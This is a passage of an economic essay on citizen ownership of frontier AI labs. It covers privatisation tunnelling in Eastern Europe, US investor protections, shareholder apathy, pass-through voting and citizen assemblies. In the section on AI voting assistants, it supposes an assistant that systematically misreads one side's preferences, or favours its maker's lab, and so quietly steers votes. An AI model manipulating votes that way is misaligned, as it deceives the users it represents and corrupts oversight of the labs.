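Here β measures how strongly the fund moves with the market, and α is the remaining return. If managers steadily drain a fund, α should be negative. For most funds β was close to 1 and α was close to zero, so their investors did about as well as if they had held the whole market. The equation fitted badly for 40% of the fraudulent funds, compared with 15% of the others. Šuterová concluded that tunnelling was "an exception, not a rule".

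Her test can identify a fund that did worse than the others, but it can't measure losses they all shared, because the index consisted of the same privatized companies that the funds owned. If insiders had drained half the value from every company in Prague, the index and the funds would both have halved, and α would still have been zero. The test would also miss a loss that investors expected from the start, because a fund that always trades 80% below the value of its holdings can still rise and fall with the market. The data also leave out funds that merged or never traded publicly. And 27 of 149 is 18%, a high rate of fraud for any country's investment funds.

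So not every fund was a fraud, but the test doesn't show how much the companies they invested in lost. The wider research on Czech companies doesn't settle that either. Iwasaki and Kočenda (2017), in *Are some owners better than others in Czech privatized firms?*, pooled 1,171 estimates from 34 studies and found that domestic private owners did no better than the state, while foreign owners did much better. Widespread tunnelling would produce that pattern, but so would a shortage of cash and know-how. The study also found publication bias strong enough to hide the true effect of many kinds of owner.

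Jandik and Rennie (2005) followed the ammunition maker Sellier & Bellot after its voucher privatization in 1993. They attributed its five years of dismal performance to the scattered ownership that the scheme imposed and to weak laws, accounting and capital markets. The same problems made it harder for an owner with a large stake to emerge and fix the company.

### Self-dealing in Russia and Bulgaria

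Russian insiders had even less to fear. The lawyers Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova, who had advised on Russia's reforms, wrote in 2000 that mass privatization was bound to produce self-dealing on a huge scale in a country that couldn't police it. They thought the oil company Yukos, which reported revenue of $8.60 a barrel in 1996, should have earned about $4 more. Oil companies could lose money this way by selling crude cheaply to traders linked to the people in charge, and the traders then resold it at the world price. In 1999 the controllers of Yukos had its production subsidiaries issue large numbers of new shares to obscure offshore firms, which diluted the stakes of the subsidiaries' other shareholders.

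Russia's voucher funds were supposed to protect citizens from insiders. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 of them for *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*. These funds made up 69% of the sector by size and held shares in about 5,000 companies. They concluded the funds had little influence because managers and workers dominated the companies. Pooling citizens' shares in a professional fund therefore offers little protection if insiders keep a majority.

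Bulgaria shows dilution most clearly, because it changed the law and researchers could compare the years before and after. The government auctioned about a thousand companies for vouchers in 1996, when small shareholders had almost no legal protection. The finance scholar Vladimir Atanasov estimated in 2005, from the prices investors paid in the auctions, that a majority owner could take more than 85% of a company's value for himself. In the model above, a controller with half the profit rights would take that much only if *k* were about 0.6, which is lower than the table's figure for weak courts.

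In 2002 Bulgaria gave all shareholders a tradable right to join in new share issues, and set rules for the price in a squeeze-out. Atanasov, Black and two colleagues reported in 2010 that small shareholders, who had been severely diluted by earlier issues, then began to take an equal part in new ones. Squeeze-out prices rose fourfold relative to company sales, and the market value of the companies most exposed to dilution rose sharply. A rule about new shares is simple to write and fairly easy to enforce, since everyone can see when a company has doubled its share count. Overpriced contracts are much harder for outsiders to spot.

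### What a regulator adds

In 2001, the economists Edward Glaeser, Simon Johnson and Andrei Shleifer compared Poland and the Czech Republic, which both had civil-law courts, a communist past and a new stock exchange. Poland set up an independent securities commission in 1991, which used its wide powers over brokers and disclosure. Its stock market grew quickly, and new private companies raised money there. The Czechs left supervision to the finance ministry, which took a hands-off approach. The Prague market declined, and over a thousand companies dropped off the exchange.

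The comparison covers only two countries, and they differed in other ways. The Prague exchange began with well over a thousand voucher companies that had never asked for a listing, so many would have left under any regulator. Warsaw admitted companies more selectively, and Poland's state firms had workers' councils that watched the managers. But the timing of the Czech recovery supports the economists' argument. In Šuterová's data, most of the breaks in the funds' behaviour fall in 1998, when the Czechs tightened the law on funds. After the break, the typical fund became less volatile and its returns improved. The main exception was the C.S. Funds, the most notorious case of tunnelling, whose prices fell and became twice as volatile.

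The World Bank had recommended the Czech model to other countries. It later admitted that its "faith in the voucher approach was misplaced", or at least overdone, and that it should have paid attention to regulating financial markets earlier.

### Where an American lab is exposed

American law starts with much stronger investor protection (a much higher *k*). When a Delaware company does a deal with its controlling shareholder, a judge can require the controller to prove that both the price and the bargaining were fair. In March 2025, the state's legislature made this test easier to avoid. In most cases, the controller now needs approval from either a committee of independent directors or a majority vote of the unconflicted shareholders, whereas the courts had come to require both. A controller who buys out all the public shareholders still needs both to avoid the test.

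Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, gives insiders more protection. Its 2025 law lets companies set the 3% minimum stake for lawsuits and requires judges to presume that a listed company's directors acted properly. To win damages, a shareholder has to prove something as serious as fraud, deliberate misconduct or a knowing breach of the law.

Federal rules require a listed company to disclose any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive or the owner of more than 5% of a class of voting stock has a material interest. Thefts like the Czech and Russian ones would therefore be hard to hide at a listed lab. Insiders would still have several legal ways to drain a lab, which exist because of how the labs are built, whether or not anyone uses them.

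The largest sums pass between labs and suppliers that also own shares in the labs. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, according to Zinner. Seven chip and cloud companies, five of which already sell to Anthropic, bought $26 billion of its stock alongside the public offering. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. The investor InterCapital describes a similar exchange with Amazon, which in April committed another $25 billion in equity, while Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

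An owner that is also a supplier can gain by overcharging the company. If Amazon overcharged Anthropic by $1 billion, it would lose about $146 million of profit through its 14.6% stake and come out $854 million ahead, ignoring tax. Citizens with 5% of the company would lose $50 million. But ordinary bargaining between companies with different owners is a decent safeguard. Amazon would need somebody at Anthropic to agree to the price, and its shares carry almost no votes. Fortune reports that a contract caps Google's stake at 15%, so Google can't gain control by buying more shares either. Anthropic can also use other suppliers. A funding announcement published by GIC, an Anthropic investor, lists computing deals with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX, whose own AI business is a direct rival.

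The disclosure rule may have a gap, though, because it covers large holders of voting stock, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares. Anthropic still described its main supply contracts in its prospectus because investors needed to know about them, but a smaller contract with a non-voting owner might never be disclosed.

When one person is on both sides of a merger, the two companies no longer bargain over the price. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI when they merged in 2026, and he also runs Tesla. Suppose a founder owns 40% of the buying company and 20% of the one it buys. For every dollar by which the buyer underpays, he gains 40 cents through the buyer and loses 20 cents through the other company. Musk was also on both sides when Tesla bought the solar-panel company SolarCity in 2016, as the largest shareholder in each. Tesla shareholders sued, arguing that Tesla had paid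 too much. A Delaware judge found in 2022 that the price was fair, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in 2023. The judge did examine the price in detail, but the process took seven years.

Splitting a lab from a larger business would create the same conflict permanently. Sanders's bill would make a company like Alphabet separate its AI work, and the public would own half of the new company but none of the rest. The new company would still need Google's data centers, chips and engineers. Suppose it had $100 billion in revenue and a fair charge for those services was $60 billion. That would leave $40 billion in profit, and the public's half would be $20 billion. If Google charged $80 billion instead, the public would get $10 billion. Alphabet's owners would lose $10 billion in the AI company but gain $20 billion at Google. The fair charge would be hard to determine because some of Google's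 chips and know-how have no outside market. The AI company could also shift profit to Google by licensing its models to Google for less than other customers pay.

American rules cover the issuing of new shares better than the other ways insiders can drain a company. Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote before a listed company privately sells new stock equal to 20% or more of its existing shares below the market price. A founder with a majority could win that vote alone, but he would then face the fairness test in court. These rules don't protect voting power, though. An ordinary Anthropic share loses voting weight whenever the company issues more Class A stock, even at full price.

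### Losing the decision without losing money

The law against tunnelling protects the value of a shareholder's stake. Citizens who want oversight also need the company to keep making the decisions they care about, and even a fair deal can move those decisions out of the company.

Suppose citizens hold enough votes in a lab to elect its directors and want outside testers to examine every model before release. The managers sell the research division to a new private company at a price that independent experts approve. The old lab keeps the brand and the customers, and pays the new company for each model. Profits hold steady and the share price may rise. But the new company, where the citizens have no votes, now decides what to train, how to test it and when it is ready. The citizens could still make the old lab refuse to sell an untested model, but they couldn't stop the new company from building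 it or selling it through somebody else.

Delaware requires a shareholder vote when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets. A lab would probably not need a vote to license its models, let a team leave or move its training runs to an affiliate's data center. The managers could also take such steps one at a time over several years, each with a sensible business reason.

Something close to this has already happened with a smaller lab. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the 70 or so employees of Inflection AI, a start-up in which it was an investor. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company, and its investors got their money back with a modest profit. But anyone who had bought shares to influence how Inflection built its next large model would have lost that influence, because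 the people who were going to build it now worked for Microsoft. California, where most of the leading labs are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so shareholders can't prevent a research team from leaving by voting against it.

Computing contracts limit the owners in a different way, because the company must keep paying even if the lab slows down. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, on Zinner's figures. If a cautious board paused training for six months, the company would still owe about $35 billion, though it could use some of the idle machines to serve customers. Some of the suppliers' money also depends on progress. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed its chips, and up to half of that is still outstanding. Such payments are small beside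 the $117 billion that the offering raised, and Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used its contract to pressure the company. The computing commitments are harder to escape, because directors whom the citizens elected next year would inherit them with most of the $900 billion still unpaid.

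## Why small shareholders rarely vote or monitor

Even if citizens kept their shares and insiders left the company intact, the citizens would still have to vote, and most small shareholders don't. Broadridge, which processes votes for more than 1,000 brokers and banks, reports in *ProxyPulse* (2025) that individual Americans voted 28% of their shares in 2025, while institutions such as funds voted 76.6%. The rate for individuals had stayed close to 30% for the previous four years. Economists call this rational apathy, meaning that a small shareholder sensibly chooses not to study or vote because the effort outweighs anything the vote can return.

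### What one vote is worth

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means found that in 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, no shareholder owned enough stock to take control, so the managers controlled the company. Few shareholders travelled to annual meetings. The rest could sign a proxy, a form that lets someone else cast their votes, and the managers picked that person. Managers could therefore keep re-electing the directors who were supposed to supervise them.

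In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs explained why citizens in a democracy learn so little about politics, and his reasoning fits shareholders too. A shareholder has a financial reason to study a vote only if

chance that her vote decides the result × her share of the gain > cost of studying and voting.

Suppose the public owns half of a lab worth $1.4 trillion, a little less than Anthropic is worth, and that half is split equally among 340 million residents. Each share is worth about $2,060. A decision that raises the company's value by 1% creates $14 billion, of which each citizen gets about $21. Even if a citizen knew her vote would decide the outcome, $21 would pay for only about 40 minutes of her time at $30 an hour, and a lab's safety report on a new model can be more than 200 pages long.

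Her vote will almost certainly not decide the outcome. Suppose the other shareholders split evenly, every citizen votes, and anyone can predict only that one side will get between 45% and 55% of the citizens' votes. That range contains 34 million possible totals, and her vote changes the result at only one of them. Her expected gain is $21 divided by 34 million, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. If only a tenth of the citizens voted, the gain would be ten times larger but still less than a thousandth of a cent. Reading safety reports or questioning directors makes no more financial sense for her than voting does.

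Together, the citizens would gain $7 billion from that decision, so they could justify spending $1 million on experts to read the test results and advise everybody. But a citizen who paid the experts herself would get only $21 back, and the other 339,999,999 would get their $21 without paying. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue interests they share, unless somebody can compel the members or reward those who help. Small groups do better because one member may gain enough to pay for everything. An investor with 1% of the lab would gain $140 million from the same decision and could hire the experts alone.

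Managers don't face this problem, because the company pays them to know its business and pays for their side of any campaign. Most directors also run unopposed. In the first half of 2025, directors at American companies won 91.8% of the votes on average, and only 473 of 22,797 failed to get a majority.

### Funds that wait for someone else to start

Since Berle and Means's time, Americans have moved money into funds, which are large enough for a 1% gain to matter. This has only partly solved the problem, and the law professors Gilson and Gordon (2013) explain why in *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism*. Fund managers attract customers by beating other funds. Suppose two managers each hold 5% of a lab, and one spends $5 million persuading the board to improve the company. The stock rises and both funds gain equally, so the manager who did the work has spent $5 million without getting ahead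 of its rival.

Gilson and Gordon call investment funds "rationally reticent" because they will vote on other people's proposals but won't make their own. Activist investors make proposals instead. They buy a modest stake in a company, work out what it should change, and ask the funds to back them. In 2021 a small investment firm, Engine No. 1, ran its own candidates for ExxonMobil's board while owning about 0.02% of the company. It won three of the 12 seats because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each voted for at least two of its candidates.

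A similar campaign could succeed at a lab without a controlling founder, even if the campaigners held very few shares. But activist investors make their money when the share price rises, so a campaign to delay a profitable model would probably have to come from a charity or a group of citizens willing to lose money on it. The funds would then have to decide whether to support it.

### Who votes, and how

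The best evidence on individual shareholders comes from *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2021), which uses anonymous records from Broadridge of nearly every American shareholder meeting from 2015 to 2017. Only 7 million of the 46 million accounts in the data voted even once in those three years.

On average, individuals voted 32% of their shares at a meeting, but only 11% of accounts took part, because people with more money vote more often. In the poorest fifth of accounts, which held an average of $588, 3% voted, compared with 15% in the richest fifth, which averaged almost $650,000. The familiar turnout figure of about 30% therefore mostly reflects the votes of wealthier investors. If a scheme gave everyone the same small stake, turnout would probably be closer to that of the small accounts.

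| Fraction of the company owned | Accounts that voted |
|---|---|
| Up to one billionth | 2.7% |
| One billionth to one hundred-millionth | 3.4% |
| One hundred-millionth to one ten-millionth | 6.4% |
| One ten-millionth to one millionth | 9.1% |

Each citizen in the $1.4 trillion example would own about 1.5 billionths of the lab. If 3.4% of the 340 million citizens voted, fewer than 12 million people would cast 1.7% of all available votes. If institutions owned the other half of the lab and voted at their 2025 rate, they would cast 38.3%. The citizens would then own half of the lab but account for about 4% of the votes cast.

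That estimate may be too low. At a company this valuable, a tiny fraction is still worth $2,060, and Brav and colleagues found that people vote more when their holding is worth more, even if it is the same fraction of the company. Public ownership of an AI lab would also be better known than most companies' annual meetings. But the accounts in the data belonged to people who had mostly chosen their stocks, and many people given shares would have no interest in them. If 11% of citizens voted, they would cast about 13% of the votes.

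Individual investors do pay some attention. They vote more at companies that are doing badly and at special meetings, which usually concern large decisions such as mergers, and those who vote tend to vote against the managers of poorly performing companies. But they mostly side with the board. At annual meetings, 76% of the shares that individuals voted followed management on every item. Only 58% of the accounts that voted did so, which suggests that smaller holders were more likely to break with management on at least one item.

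Small shareholders' votes can change results. Brav and colleagues found that, among the contested proposals in their data, 122 that passed would have failed without individual votes, and 39 that failed would have passed. Removing the votes of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had a similar effect. If individuals had voted like other shareholders in the close contests, 35 management proposals that passed would have failed, and 17 shareholder proposals that failed would have passed. So individual votes, weighted by shares, have on balance protected managers.

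### People vote in elections anyway

The arithmetic of rational apathy predicts that almost nobody will vote in a national election, yet about 64% of eligible Americans voted for president in 2024. Andrew Gelman and two colleagues estimated that an average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidential election of 2008. Political scientists often deal with this by adding a term to the calculation. A person votes if

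*PB* − *C* + *D* > 0,

where *P* is the chance of deciding the result, *B* the benefit of winning, *C* the cost of voting, and *D* whatever she gets from the act itself, such as the satisfaction of doing her duty or supporting her side. When *P* is tiny, *D* has to exceed *C*.

Shareholders seem to have a *D* as well, though a small one. Among people who owned less than a billionth of a company, 2.7% still voted, and some people voted at companies where a single institution owned more than half of the stock, so their votes could not have changed the result. Shareholders were also more likely to vote if they lived in a county with high turnout in the 2016 presidential election. But voters in an election have neighbours who ask whether they voted, parties that knock on their doors, and months of free news coverage, while a shareholder gets an email from her broker.

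A better objection to the arithmetic is that voters care about other people. Gelman, Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan made this argument about elections in 2007. If a citizen believes that keeping a dangerous model off the market is worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans, she puts the benefit at $3.4 billion instead of $21. Dividing that by 34 million makes her vote worth $100, which would justify several hours of reading.

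This reasoning should apply to an AI lab if it applies to any company, because so much of the possible harm falls on people other than the owners. So far there is very little sign of it in shareholder votes. Brav and colleagues found no significant rise in turnout at annual meetings with environmental or social proposals on the ballot. Boards could usually ignore those proposals, so public-spirited shareholders had little reason to vote on them. A binding vote over a lab's directors might draw many more people, but nobody has tried one with a whole country as shareholders.

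British Gas is an example of what might happen if citizens owned shares in AI labs. In 1995, nine years after the government sold the company, several thousand small shareholders went to its annual meeting in London to protest against a 75% pay rise for the chief executive, Cedric Brown. Institutional investors had already sent in votes supporting the board, and the small shareholders' resolution on pay lost.

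Small shareholders had more success at the American cinema chain AMC, where about 4 million individuals owned more than 80% of the stock in 2021. The company wanted permission to issue 25 million new shares, which would have diluted their holdings. Approval needed a majority of all shares, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. AMC withdrew the plan that July, with its owners visibly divided.

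The victory didn't last, because in 2022 AMC issued a new type of voting stock that it could create without asking shareholders. When owners of this stock gave no voting instructions, a bank voted their shares in the same proportions as those of owners who did. An investment firm bought a large block and agreed to support management, and AMC won permission for its new shares in March 2023. The small shareholders' apathy, which had blocked management under the earlier voting rule, helped it under the new one.

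### Choosing how a fund votes

Since 2022 the largest index managers have offered pass-through voting programmes, which let investors take part with less effort. Investors spend a few minutes choosing a voting policy from a short menu, and that policy covers thousands of votes. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports that more than 900 funds offered such programmes in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier.

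Vanguard publishes the most detail about individuals. Semafor's *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* reports that by July 2025 about 82,000 of Vanguard's 10 million eligible investors, less than 1%, had chosen a voting policy, and that BlackRock and State Street had seen similar uptake. Vanguard (2025) put participation at nearly 10%, but only among customers who held the funds directly with Vanguard instead of through a broker or an employer.

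Participation then rose sixfold. Vanguard (2026) counted 507,000 participating investors that September, about 2.3% of the 22 million it had reported as eligible in February. They held $151 billion of the roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets. Nearly 80 retirement plans had also joined on behalf of more than a million members, but in those plans the sponsor, usually an employer, chooses the policy. Participants can already pick policies for more funds that will join in 2027, so participation should keep growing.

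Most investors who choose a voting policy do not choose a very independent one. Weighted by money, 38% of the 2026 selections were for following each company's board, and 28% were for leaving the decision to the fund. About a third went to other policies, mainly one focused on financial returns and another on environmental and social issues. That third represents roughly $50 billion, or a little over 1% of the eligible money.

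BlackRock reports much higher participation, with $923 billion of an eligible $3.96 trillion, or 23%, committed by June 30, 2026. But its programme began with institutions, which have staff to make such decisions, and BlackRock doesn't say how many individuals take part. The rate was also 23% at the end of 2023, when clients had committed nearly $600 billion of an eligible $2.6 trillion.

Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026), in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, argue that pass-through voting can't spread power much even if it becomes popular. Most investors will never choose a voting policy, so the manager keeps their votes. Those who do choose can only accept a policy that somebody else wrote, often one of the advisory firms that already tell institutions how to vote. This also limits oversight of AI labs, because an investor who wants to vote against directors of any lab that refuses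 outside testers can't give that instruction unless someone adds the policy to the list.

### Letting an AI assistant vote

Small changes in the effort of voting have large effects on turnout. Companies can send shareholders a full paper package with a ballot, or a one-page notice directing them to a website. Brav and colleagues compared turnout before and after companies switched, using shareholders who had chosen their own delivery method as a control group. Among those who had not chosen, turnout fell from about 9% to 6% when companies dropped the paper ballot and rose from about 6% to 10% when they restored it. The drop came from people who had voted by post or telephone, whose turnout fell by 45 percentage points. People who already voted online kept voting as before.

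An AI assistant might reduce the effort of voting much further. A shareholder could tell it once, in ordinary language, that she wants outside testers to examine every model and otherwise cares about returns, and it would read each company's ballot and vote for her. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes going beyond explicit instructions by training a model on each shareholder's preferences to predict how she would vote if she had far more time and knowledge.

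Some evidence suggests that such predictions can work. In 2024 Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo trained language models on Brazilians' opinions about policies from the 2022 presidential campaign. The models predicted people's views on other policies better than a rule that assumed everyone agreed with their preferred candidate. But these were political proposals that people could judge for themselves. Nobody knows what an uninformed citizen would have thought about a lab's testing policy after a week of study, so a model's prediction of it is hard to check.

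Small shareholders would also need their brokers' cooperation to vote by standing policy. Americans who own shares directly generally can't give their brokers such a policy and have to vote on each item of each ballot. In September 2025 the SEC's staff allowed ExxonMobil to offer its individual shareholders standing instructions, but the only option in the company's programme is to vote as the board recommends. Anyone who wants to vote differently must still vote item by item, which takes much more effort than supporting management.

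An assistant's supplier could steer votes more subtly. Suppose an assistant votes for 100 million citizens who are evenly divided over whether a lab should admit outside testers. If it misreads one in ten citizens at random, the mistakes cancel out, but if it misreads one in ten supporters of the proposal and no opponents, the proposal loses by 55% to 45%. No individual would notice much wrong, because the assistant would still vote as 95% of its users wanted.

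Asking an AI assistant how to vote creates a severe conflict of interest at a frontier lab, because the labs make the most popular assistants. A citizen might ask Google's Gemini how to vote on the directors of Google's parent company. Even if Google didn't tamper with the answer, training could leave the model with a mild preference for Google's arguments, or the assistant could rely on Google's own account of its safety work because that is the longest document available. Giving the same instructions to several companies' models would expose a bias towards any one lab. This comparison would be less useful on a question such as whether governments should test all new models, where competing labs may have the same interest.

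Assistants don't solve the take-up problem either. Vanguard's programme already asks for only one decision, and about 98% of eligible investors haven't made it. Vanguard says its research found that 57% of investors want to take part in voting programmes, and in April 2026 it let them choose a policy by voice. The low take-up suggests that the few minutes required aren't the only obstacle. If the government switched on an assistant for everyone who did nothing, turnout would be very high, but whoever wrote the default instructions would control most of the citizens' votes.

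### Asking 150 people to decide for the rest

Hart and colleagues suggest giving the decision to a small random group of investors and paying them to take it seriously. Their example is an index fund that follows the S&P 500. Each autumn the fund would draw 150 investors by lottery, giving larger investors more tickets and adjusting the draw so that the group matched the fund's investors in characteristics such as sex. Members would have equal votes. They would choose the topics over a first weekend, then spend a month reading evidence and consulting experts they had chosen. They would then meet again to agree on guidelines for the fund's votes in the coming year. At first the fund could overrule them, but it would have to explain why in detail. Investors who disagreed could opt out and direct their own votes.

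This gets around rational apathy. On a closely balanced question, a member of a group of 150 has about a 1 in 15 chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with 1 in 34 million for the citizen in the earlier example. She would also get $200 a day. The exercise would cost about $1.1 million, while Vanguard collects $480 million in annual fees on its S&P 500 funds.

A random group can misrepresent the people it stands for, so Hart and colleagues use two calculations to choose its size. If a fraction *x* of investors holds some view, the chance that at least one member of a group of *n* shares it is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ. With 150 members, there is a 95% chance that at least one shares a view held by 2% of investors. The larger danger is that a minority position wins by chance. If 49% of investors favour a policy, it would win a simple majority of the 150 more than a third of the time. Hart and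 colleagues therefore require a 60% majority, which cuts the risk to well under 1%.

Earlier experiments show that ordinary people can do this kind of work. In 2024 a Dutch pension fund for shop workers brought 55 randomly chosen members to Utrecht for three days, and they approved 49 proposals on responsible investment for its board to consider. In 2025, 56 Norwegians met over several months to discuss their country's oil fund and sent 19 recommendations to parliament. Meta has also gathered large online groups, including 1,545 people in four countries who voted in 2023 on principles for how AI chatbots should treat users. Irish voters approved same-sex marriage and legal abortion after assemblies had recommended them. In British Columbia, 58% of voters backed the new electoral system that a citizens' assembly proposed, but the government required 60%.

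None of the investment or company groups had binding power, and their influence on decisions is unclear. Hart and colleagues answer that companies listen when big funds threaten to vote against their directors. After State Street began pressing for women on boards and the other two managers joined in, 495 American companies appointed at least one woman. But in 2025 SEC staff warned funds about tying their votes for directors to a policy, which has made such threats riskier.

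Random selection makes members harder to corrupt than politicians, because they can stay anonymous, serve only once, and mostly have no career in the industry to protect. They don't simply defer to experts either. Members of the French climate convention rejected the carbon tax that economists and President Macron favoured. An AI assembly would have more trouble finding independent experts, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the labs, used to work for them, or hope to. It could still hear from academics and government testers, but members would need help finding out who was paying each expert.

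Volunteering may also skew the group, since people who already worry about AI would be more likely to accept. The researchers would let members set the agenda only after the draw, so that nobody could join because of a single issue. A fund can also survey its investors beforehand and balance the group by their opinions, which seems essential for AI.

An assembly would suit some safety decisions better than a mass vote. Like an annual meeting, it would come too late to stop a particular release, but it could decide each autumn to vote the shares against directors of any lab that had refused outside testing. With only 150 members, it might also be allowed to see confidential test results if the members agreed to secrecy and promised not to trade.

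The same method could work for shares that citizens own directly, if the law made the assembly's decision the default for anyone who gave no instructions. In the $1.4 trillion example, citizens would go from casting about 4% of the votes to casting their full half. With a 60% rule, 90 people could direct nearly all of those votes, which would give a lab a strong reason to find out who they were.

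## Whether citizen-owners would vote for caution

Even an assembly that represented citizens perfectly would make a lab more careful only if citizens were willing to lose money for it. A citizen-owner gains when the lab moves fast and earns more, but like any resident, she could lose her job, her savings or her life if one of its models caused a disaster.

### What a risk is worth to an owner

If the public owned half of the same $1.4 trillion lab, each of 340 million residents would hold $2,060 of stock. If managers could raise the lab's value 10% by skipping outside tests on a new model, each resident would gain $206.

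To compare that with a risk of dying, she needs a price for her own survival. Regulators estimate one from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work. If workers want $1,000 a year more for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year, their choices imply a value of $10 million per life. American agencies use somewhat higher figures, such as the Department of Transportation's $13.7 million for 2024. A selfish owner should oppose the decision if

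added risk of death > her gain ÷ the value she puts on survival.

With a gain of $206 and a value of $10 million, her limit is a risk of death of about 1 in 50,000, roughly the average American's risk of dying in any 20 hours. At that limit, about 7,000 Americans would be expected to die in exchange for $70 billion of extra value in public hands. If the danger were worldwide, the expected toll would be about 170,000, mostly people who own no shares and have no vote.

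| Stake in the lab | Gain from a 10% rise | Largest added risk of death worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| $2,060 | $206 | 1 in 50,000 |
| $200,000 | $20,000 | 1 in 500 |
| $20 million | $2 million | 1 in 5 |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | No limit |

Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds about $20 billion in ordinary shares. The $10 million figure comes from people of ordinary means facing small risks, and a billionaire would pay far more to stay alive. Read literally, the last row therefore gives an absurd result, that a founder would accept certain death for another $2 billion. A founder who valued survival at the whole $20 billion would have a limit of 10%, still almost 5,000 times the citizen's.

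Risk aversion would lower his limit further, because an extra $2 billion changes very little in the life of someone who already has $20 billion. After giving away the 80% that the founders have pledged, he would keep only $400 million of the gain, though he may care a lot about what the rest would pay for. Founders still stand to gain much more money from speed than a citizen does, but the arithmetic doesn't prove that they are reckless.

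The citizen may also be less cautious than the table suggests. If wages dwindle, as Growiec and colleagues expect, someone living on a $200,000 stake might need the $20,000 that voting for the tests would cost them. Faster AI could also save lives. If the untested model brought forward medical advances that cut American deaths by a quarter of 1% for one year, the lives saved would offset the added risk.

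A citizen-owner's biggest difficulty is that nobody can tell her whether a release adds 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 5 million to her risk of death. Two citizens with the same stock and values could therefore reasonably vote in opposite ways.

### Voting for other people's safety

So far, the citizen-owner has been assumed to be entirely selfish. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, two of the economists behind the investor assembly, think most shareholders aren't. Their 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, disputes Milton Friedman's argument that managers should make as much money as the rules allow and leave good works to individuals.

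Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman about charity, since a shareholder can give away her dividends as easily as the company can. But they argue that some profits can't be separated from the harm of earning them, as when Walmart sells high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. A shareholder who spent her extra profit on gun control might do less good than Walmart could by not selling the magazines. A dangerous model release is similar, because a citizen-owner couldn't undo the harm by spending a $206 dividend.

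Managers should therefore pursue what shareholders want, including their concern for others, and hold votes to find out what that is. In the model, a voter puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on harm to other people. She prefers the clean option if

clean profit > dirty profit − λ × harm.

If the dirty option earns $150 and does $60 of damage, and the clean one earns $100 and does none, the clean one is better for society by $10. But a shareholder votes for it only if λ, the weight she gives the damage relative to profit, is above 5/6, so shareholders with a moderate conscience would choose the dirty option.

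The 2017 model assumes that a voter feels responsible only for her own fraction of the harm. The size of her stake then cancels out, so a citizen and a founder with the same λ vote the same way. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) drops this assumption, and small shareholders then become much more cautious than large ones.

They illustrate it with DuPont, which in 1984 could have incinerated a toxic chemical for about $19 million instead of releasing it into the Ohio River, where the harm came to about $350 million. The Bronfman family owned some 20% of DuPont and would have lost $3.8 million by incinerating. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost 19 cents. (The example is hypothetical, as there is no evidence that the family had any part in the decision.)

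The same reasoning applies to a lab. Say a delay costs it $14 billion, or 1% of its value, and prevents $100 billion of expected harm. The citizen votes for the delay if she would give up $21 to make everyone else about $86 billion better off. A founder with a $20 billion stake would have to give up $200 million for the same benefit. If most shareholders care about others even slightly, a vote produces the socially best decision, and having millions of small owners becomes an advantage.

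Whether citizen-owners would vote for caution may depend heavily on how responsible they feel for the harm a lab causes. Someone with one share in an oil company probably doesn't feel to blame for a spill, but she might if the company had asked her to vote on the pipeline.

Selling shares in protest works much worse than voting, because investors who care less buy the stock as soon as it gets cheaper, and the company ends up with less scrupulous owners. A vote binds all shareholders, including those who voted against it, just as a tax applies to people who opposed it.

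Shareholders who care about safety may even sell to a buyer they would have voted against. Suppose a lab is worth $100 a share if run carefully and $150 if run recklessly. A bidder offers $120 and announces that he will later force anyone who refuses to sell at $110. Each small owner knows that her refusal won't stop him, so she takes the $120. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". American courts and takeover defences now largely prevent bids like this, and founders could block one at most labs. But citizens who sold their shares one by one on the market could produce the same result over several years.

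The theory also assumes that people vote as if their own vote would decide the result. It almost never would, so voting to give up $21 costs a citizen practically nothing. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky compared such voters to fans cheering at a match. Citizens might vote for a delay to punish billionaires, or against it out of pride in American technology, without weighing the cost or the danger. Broccardo and colleagues concede that voters who count the harm avoided but ignore the cost will demand too much caution.

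Some evidence suggests that people put conscience ahead of returns when their vote has real consequences. Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets reported in 2021 that a Dutch pension fund had let its members decide whether it should press companies harder on sustainability. About two-thirds said yes, even though some of them expected lower returns. This result counters the suspicion that people are generous only in surveys, but members also knew that thousands of others were voting, so any one vote was unlikely to decide the outcome.

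### Owners of every lab

A shareholder who wants caution may still vote against it for fear of losing business to a rival. Someone who owns the same fraction of every lab doesn't have that worry. If OpenAI released a model a month early and took $30 billion of value from Anthropic, a person who owned only OpenAI would gain, but a person with the same fraction of both would gain nothing and still bear the extra risk. Sanders's fund would own half of every American lab, while Musk's gift gives children a stake in one competitor.

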